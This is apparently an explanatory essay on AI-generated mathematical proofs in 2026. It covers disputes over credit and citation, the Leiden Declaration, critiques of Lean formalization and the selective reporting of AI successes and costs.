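The other complaint was about the non-sofic group, where the manuscript credits earlier work better than the announcement does. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge told Scientific American that the key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 (by Gábor Kun) and 2019 (by Kun and Andreas Thom), so the field had not been at a standstill. Kun's employer, the Rényi Institute (2026), says the manuscript names both results as its main inputs. Fournier-Facio also thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to give credit, and he blames the "big PR machine" for the remaining problems. The magazine's statement that both proofs used earlier ideas "without properly citing them" is therefore too harsh on the non-sofic proof.

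According to the institute, the new part of that proof is a method for matching up the separate pieces, called expanders, that Kun's theorem produces. Thom says that he and a colleague in Dresden had spent months working on this matching problem in private ChatGPT sessions. He asked OpenAI whether those sessions had entered the training data and, Notebookcheck reports, considers the answer misleading. OpenAI had not publicly responded to his posts when Notebookcheck wrote about them. Outsiders can't determine whether the sessions were included without access to the training data.

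An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and planned small updates to the paper. OpenAI also removed the sentence about a decade without progress, and now says in the announcement that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on" a long-standing problem. Miller added on 16 August that he had still received no reply.

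Sometimes credit has to be shared because people reached the same result independently. While OpenAI was preparing its disproof of Connes's conjecture, it learned that Shuoxing Zhou had independently found a counterexample, partly with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to noze, the manuscript mentions this. Such coincidences should become more common as more people use similar models on the same famous problems.

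### The Leiden Declaration

Two months before the ten results, 16 mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026). It starts from values they want to preserve. Proofs should give both certainty and understanding. Specific people should take credit for results and answer for their correctness. Anyone should in principle be able to follow an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment. Mathematicians should judge for themselves which questions matter.

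They see AI as a threat to each of these. Models produce plausible but wrong arguments, and a formal proof can mislead when its code doesn't match the theorem in the text. Models also draw on published work without citing it. Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, on schedules set by the market, which tends to exaggerate the tool's role and play down the people whose work made it possible. Researchers may start choosing problems because AI can solve them.

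Alper and colleagues recommend that mathematicians disclose the tools and computing resources they used, provide formal proofs where feasible, and actively look for the sources of an AI's ideas. If mathematicians can't attribute an idea satisfactorily, they should say so in the paper. Organizations might require a human description of the central arguments in an AI-generated proof. Alper and colleagues also want authors to be able to keep their work out of training data, and they call for publicly funded laboratories and regulation of the AI industry. They are uneasy that formal proof, because software can check it without human help, gives companies an almost unlimited supply of training feedback for general-purpose models, some of which may be used in warfare or mass surveillance.

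The International Mathematical Union endorsed the Leiden Declaration, whose *Signatories* page has listed 4,443 names. According to Gizmodo, the union's secretary general, Christoph Sorger, wrote that he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence.

OpenAI responded to the Declaration in its August announcement, expressing respect for the signatories but disagreeing about authorship. The Declaration reserves credit for people, while OpenAI argues that putting human names on a proof "generated entirely by an AI system" would misrepresent how it came about. OpenAI is the manuscript's only named author, and it isn't obvious which person could take the credit instead. When the same question came up over the unit distance proof, a reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggested crediting the person who wrote the prompt, and another replied that an AI had written it.

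The disagreement about names matters less than the difference over responsibility. OpenAI accepts responsibility for the correctness of its proofs, which is the part Lean can check. Under the Declaration, human authors are also responsible for complete and accurate citations. OpenAI made no such commitment in its announcement, and Miller's complaint is about citations. A company could address this by having specialists search the literature before publication, without settling who the author is.

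The Declaration's demand for peer review is harder to meet. Referees could perhaps handle ten papers, but OpenAI released 722 in October. Checking proofs in Lean can replace some of the referees' work on correctness, which would leave them more time for the questions that Lean can't settle.

### When formal proofs do harm

After OpenAI's October release, enthusiasts called for AI to formalize all of mathematics as soon as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who have spent years promoting Lean, share the goal but fear that doing it badly would cause lasting damage.

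Avigad and colleagues argue that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. In February 2026, Math, Inc. used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's sphere-packing theorems while a group of mathematicians was already working on them. The group tried to clean up the AI's code for the eight-dimensional theorem but decided it was easier to discard it and write their own, still with help from AI. Avigad and colleagues expect Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value either. Hardly anyone doubted these theorems, so the point of formalizing them was to produce more than a check of correctness, such as reusable definitions or a better way to organize the subject.

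Correctness matters much more when a result is new. Avigad and colleagues accept that the Lean proof played a key role in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, because there now seems little doubt that the solution is right even though the written proof is "mostly incomprehensible". The result also caused anger over credit, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, publicly accused OpenAI of improper conduct. Avigad and colleagues add that focusing only on correctness may discourage the exploration and understanding that the Millennium Prize was meant to encourage.

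They conclude that a "lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all". They warn that an expensive library nobody uses could discourage good research, disrupt the habits that research depends on, and make a second attempt hard to start. Their examples show wasted effort more clearly than lasting harm. The sphere-packing group finished a good version anyway, and Buzzard is continuing with his own proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But Buzzard already had his grant, and a young mathematician might find it much harder to get funding for a careful formalization of something an AI company has already "done".

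Avigad and colleagues also praise OpenAI's work on unit distances and Anthropic's work on the density of the Riemann zeta function's zeros, because both added to understanding and other mathematicians went on to use them.

### Building on a proof that nobody can explain

According to Torres's summary, Terence Tao compared three new AI-assisted results on 20 November 2026 by how far people had "digested" them. The first was a readable proof that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down. The second, on the Navier–Stokes equations, was readable but incomplete. Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis was the least digested, because it existed only in Lean.

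This is not an order of certainty, since several checkers had accepted Alpöge's proof of the ordinary hypothesis by the next day.

A theorem is useful even if nobody understands its proof. Many published results have the form "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, then …", and a valid proof of the hypothesis would remove the condition from all of them. Someone who applies a theorem needs to know exactly what it states and that it is true, and Lean is very good at establishing the second.

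Checked results can also make researchers bolder. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) uses Lean proofs as "checkpoints". In his field, differential equations, a paper of more than 100 pages typically has five or six parts that must all fit together, and an error in one can ruin the rest. Once Lean has accepted a part, he can build on it and take bigger risks with what follows. But Taylor knows what his own proofs are meant to show, so his experience is weaker evidence about proofs that no person has followed.

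A proof's methods are much harder to reuse if you don't understand the proof. MathWorld records that after OpenAI announced the non-sofic group, Kun and Thom strengthened one of the arguments behind it, and Fournier-Facio constructed another such group with extra properties. They had a written argument to work from, and a bare certificate that a non-sofic group exists would have helped them much less.

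*FrontierMath Erdős*, whose 68 open problems Bloom chose, has two examples of what reading a checked proof can add. Problem 1 is about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this with a Lean proof based on matrices. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom found a more natural way to see the argument, in terms of lattices.

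Problem 74 concerns networks that are almost "bipartite", meaning that after deleting a few links, one could split the points into two groups with links only between the groups. The Lean theorem establishes that three colours are enough to colour the points so that linked points always differ, provided the permitted number of deletions grows slowly enough with the network's size, n. The theorem doesn't include a specific rate. The proof appears to give one, about log n / log log n, but a person can find it only by reading the proof.

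Both examples are evidence that a checked proof can be the start of an explanation. Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University would still object to treating the theorem as the goal. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), he calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematics and human understanding its product. On that view, Alpöge's release supplied only the residue. Mathematicians do at least know from it that there is an explanation to find, and they have the code to work from. Scott Aaronson, in a post that Torres summarizes, expects distilling the ideas to take years.

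A Lean certificate alone doesn't meet the Clay Mathematics Institute's conditions for a Millennium Prize. Under the rules the institute adopted in 2018, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and the mathematical community must generally accept it. So neither the Riemann Hypothesis nor the Navier–Stokes result of 2026 can earn the prize before the second half of 2028.

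These rules require mathematicians to accept a proof, which they can do without understanding it. Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine*, also cited by Torres, expected mathematicians to accept the Riemann proof before anyone understood it, provided the code passed its checks. The two-year wait gives people time to find mistakes, but in this case it may be more useful for finding an explanation.

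### Successes without a count of attempts

In a lecture quoted in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Tao said of AI results in mathematics that "successes are announced and failures are not". Requiring a formal check makes the announced results more reliable, but it doesn't show how many failures came before them.

Suppose a system attempts 1,000 problems and writes valid proofs for 20 and convincing but flawed proofs for the other 980. If human referees miss 2% of the flawed proofs, about 20 of them are published, and half of the published results are wrong. A sound checker rejects every flawed proof, so all 20 published results are right, but the system has solved only 2% of the problems it attempted. Another system that solved 20 problems out of 40 would have a success rate of 50%, and its published list would look the same.

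Costs are misleading in the same way. *FrontierMath Erdős* gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra one attempt at each of its 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 per attempt. The model settled two of them, at costs of $218 and $247, an average of about $233. If each of the 66 failures counts as $300, the true cost is

($218 + $247 + 66 × $300) / 2 ≈ $10,100

for each conjecture settled. Reporting only the successful attempts would make the results look more than 40 times cheaper than they were.

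OpenAI's figure of $2,000 for ten results, or $200 each, covers the tokens needed to find the solutions it published, and OpenAI calls those ten results "a selection". Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had paid to attempt without getting a solution. (He took the $2,000 to be the price of each result, but OpenAI gives it as the total.) There may have been few failures, but nobody outside the company can tell. The figure also leaves out the cost of training and of the people who prepared the manuscripts.

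Other releases allow a rough estimate of the success rate. OpenAI's October papers had results on about 9% of the problems its model had worked on, and AlphaProof Nexus solved between 2% and 3% of its Erdős statements. These rates can't be compared directly, because one list of problems may be much easier than the other. *FrontierMath Erdős* allows a direct comparison by giving every model the same problems, chosen in advance for their interest and difficulty. The other four models tested, including Claude Fable 5.1, settled none of them.

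A single attempt can also make a model look weaker than it is. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra settled five of the 68 conjectures, at a total cost of over $220,000. It succeeded in all six attempts at problem 74 but in only one of three at problem 548. In some failed attempts, the model may have had a good argument but been unable to formalize it in Lean.

One success is enough to show that a system can sometimes solve a famous open problem, and the August results show this. Bloom had long criticized the use of Erdős problems to measure AI progress, because many of the ones AI solved were obscure and could be solved with familiar methods. He makes an exception for problems 146 and 183, both among the ten results, and for the unit distance problem, and calls their solution a watershed. Showing that the system usually solves famous open problems, or does so cheaply, requires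 a record of every attempt.

First Proof, another project described in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have solved in their own research but never published. In the second round, the organizers ran four systems on ten problems, and 30 expert referees judged the 39 written proofs without knowing their source. Besides correctness, the referees assessed novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof received a passing grade. This process takes a lot of expert time, and referees must repeat it for every new system.
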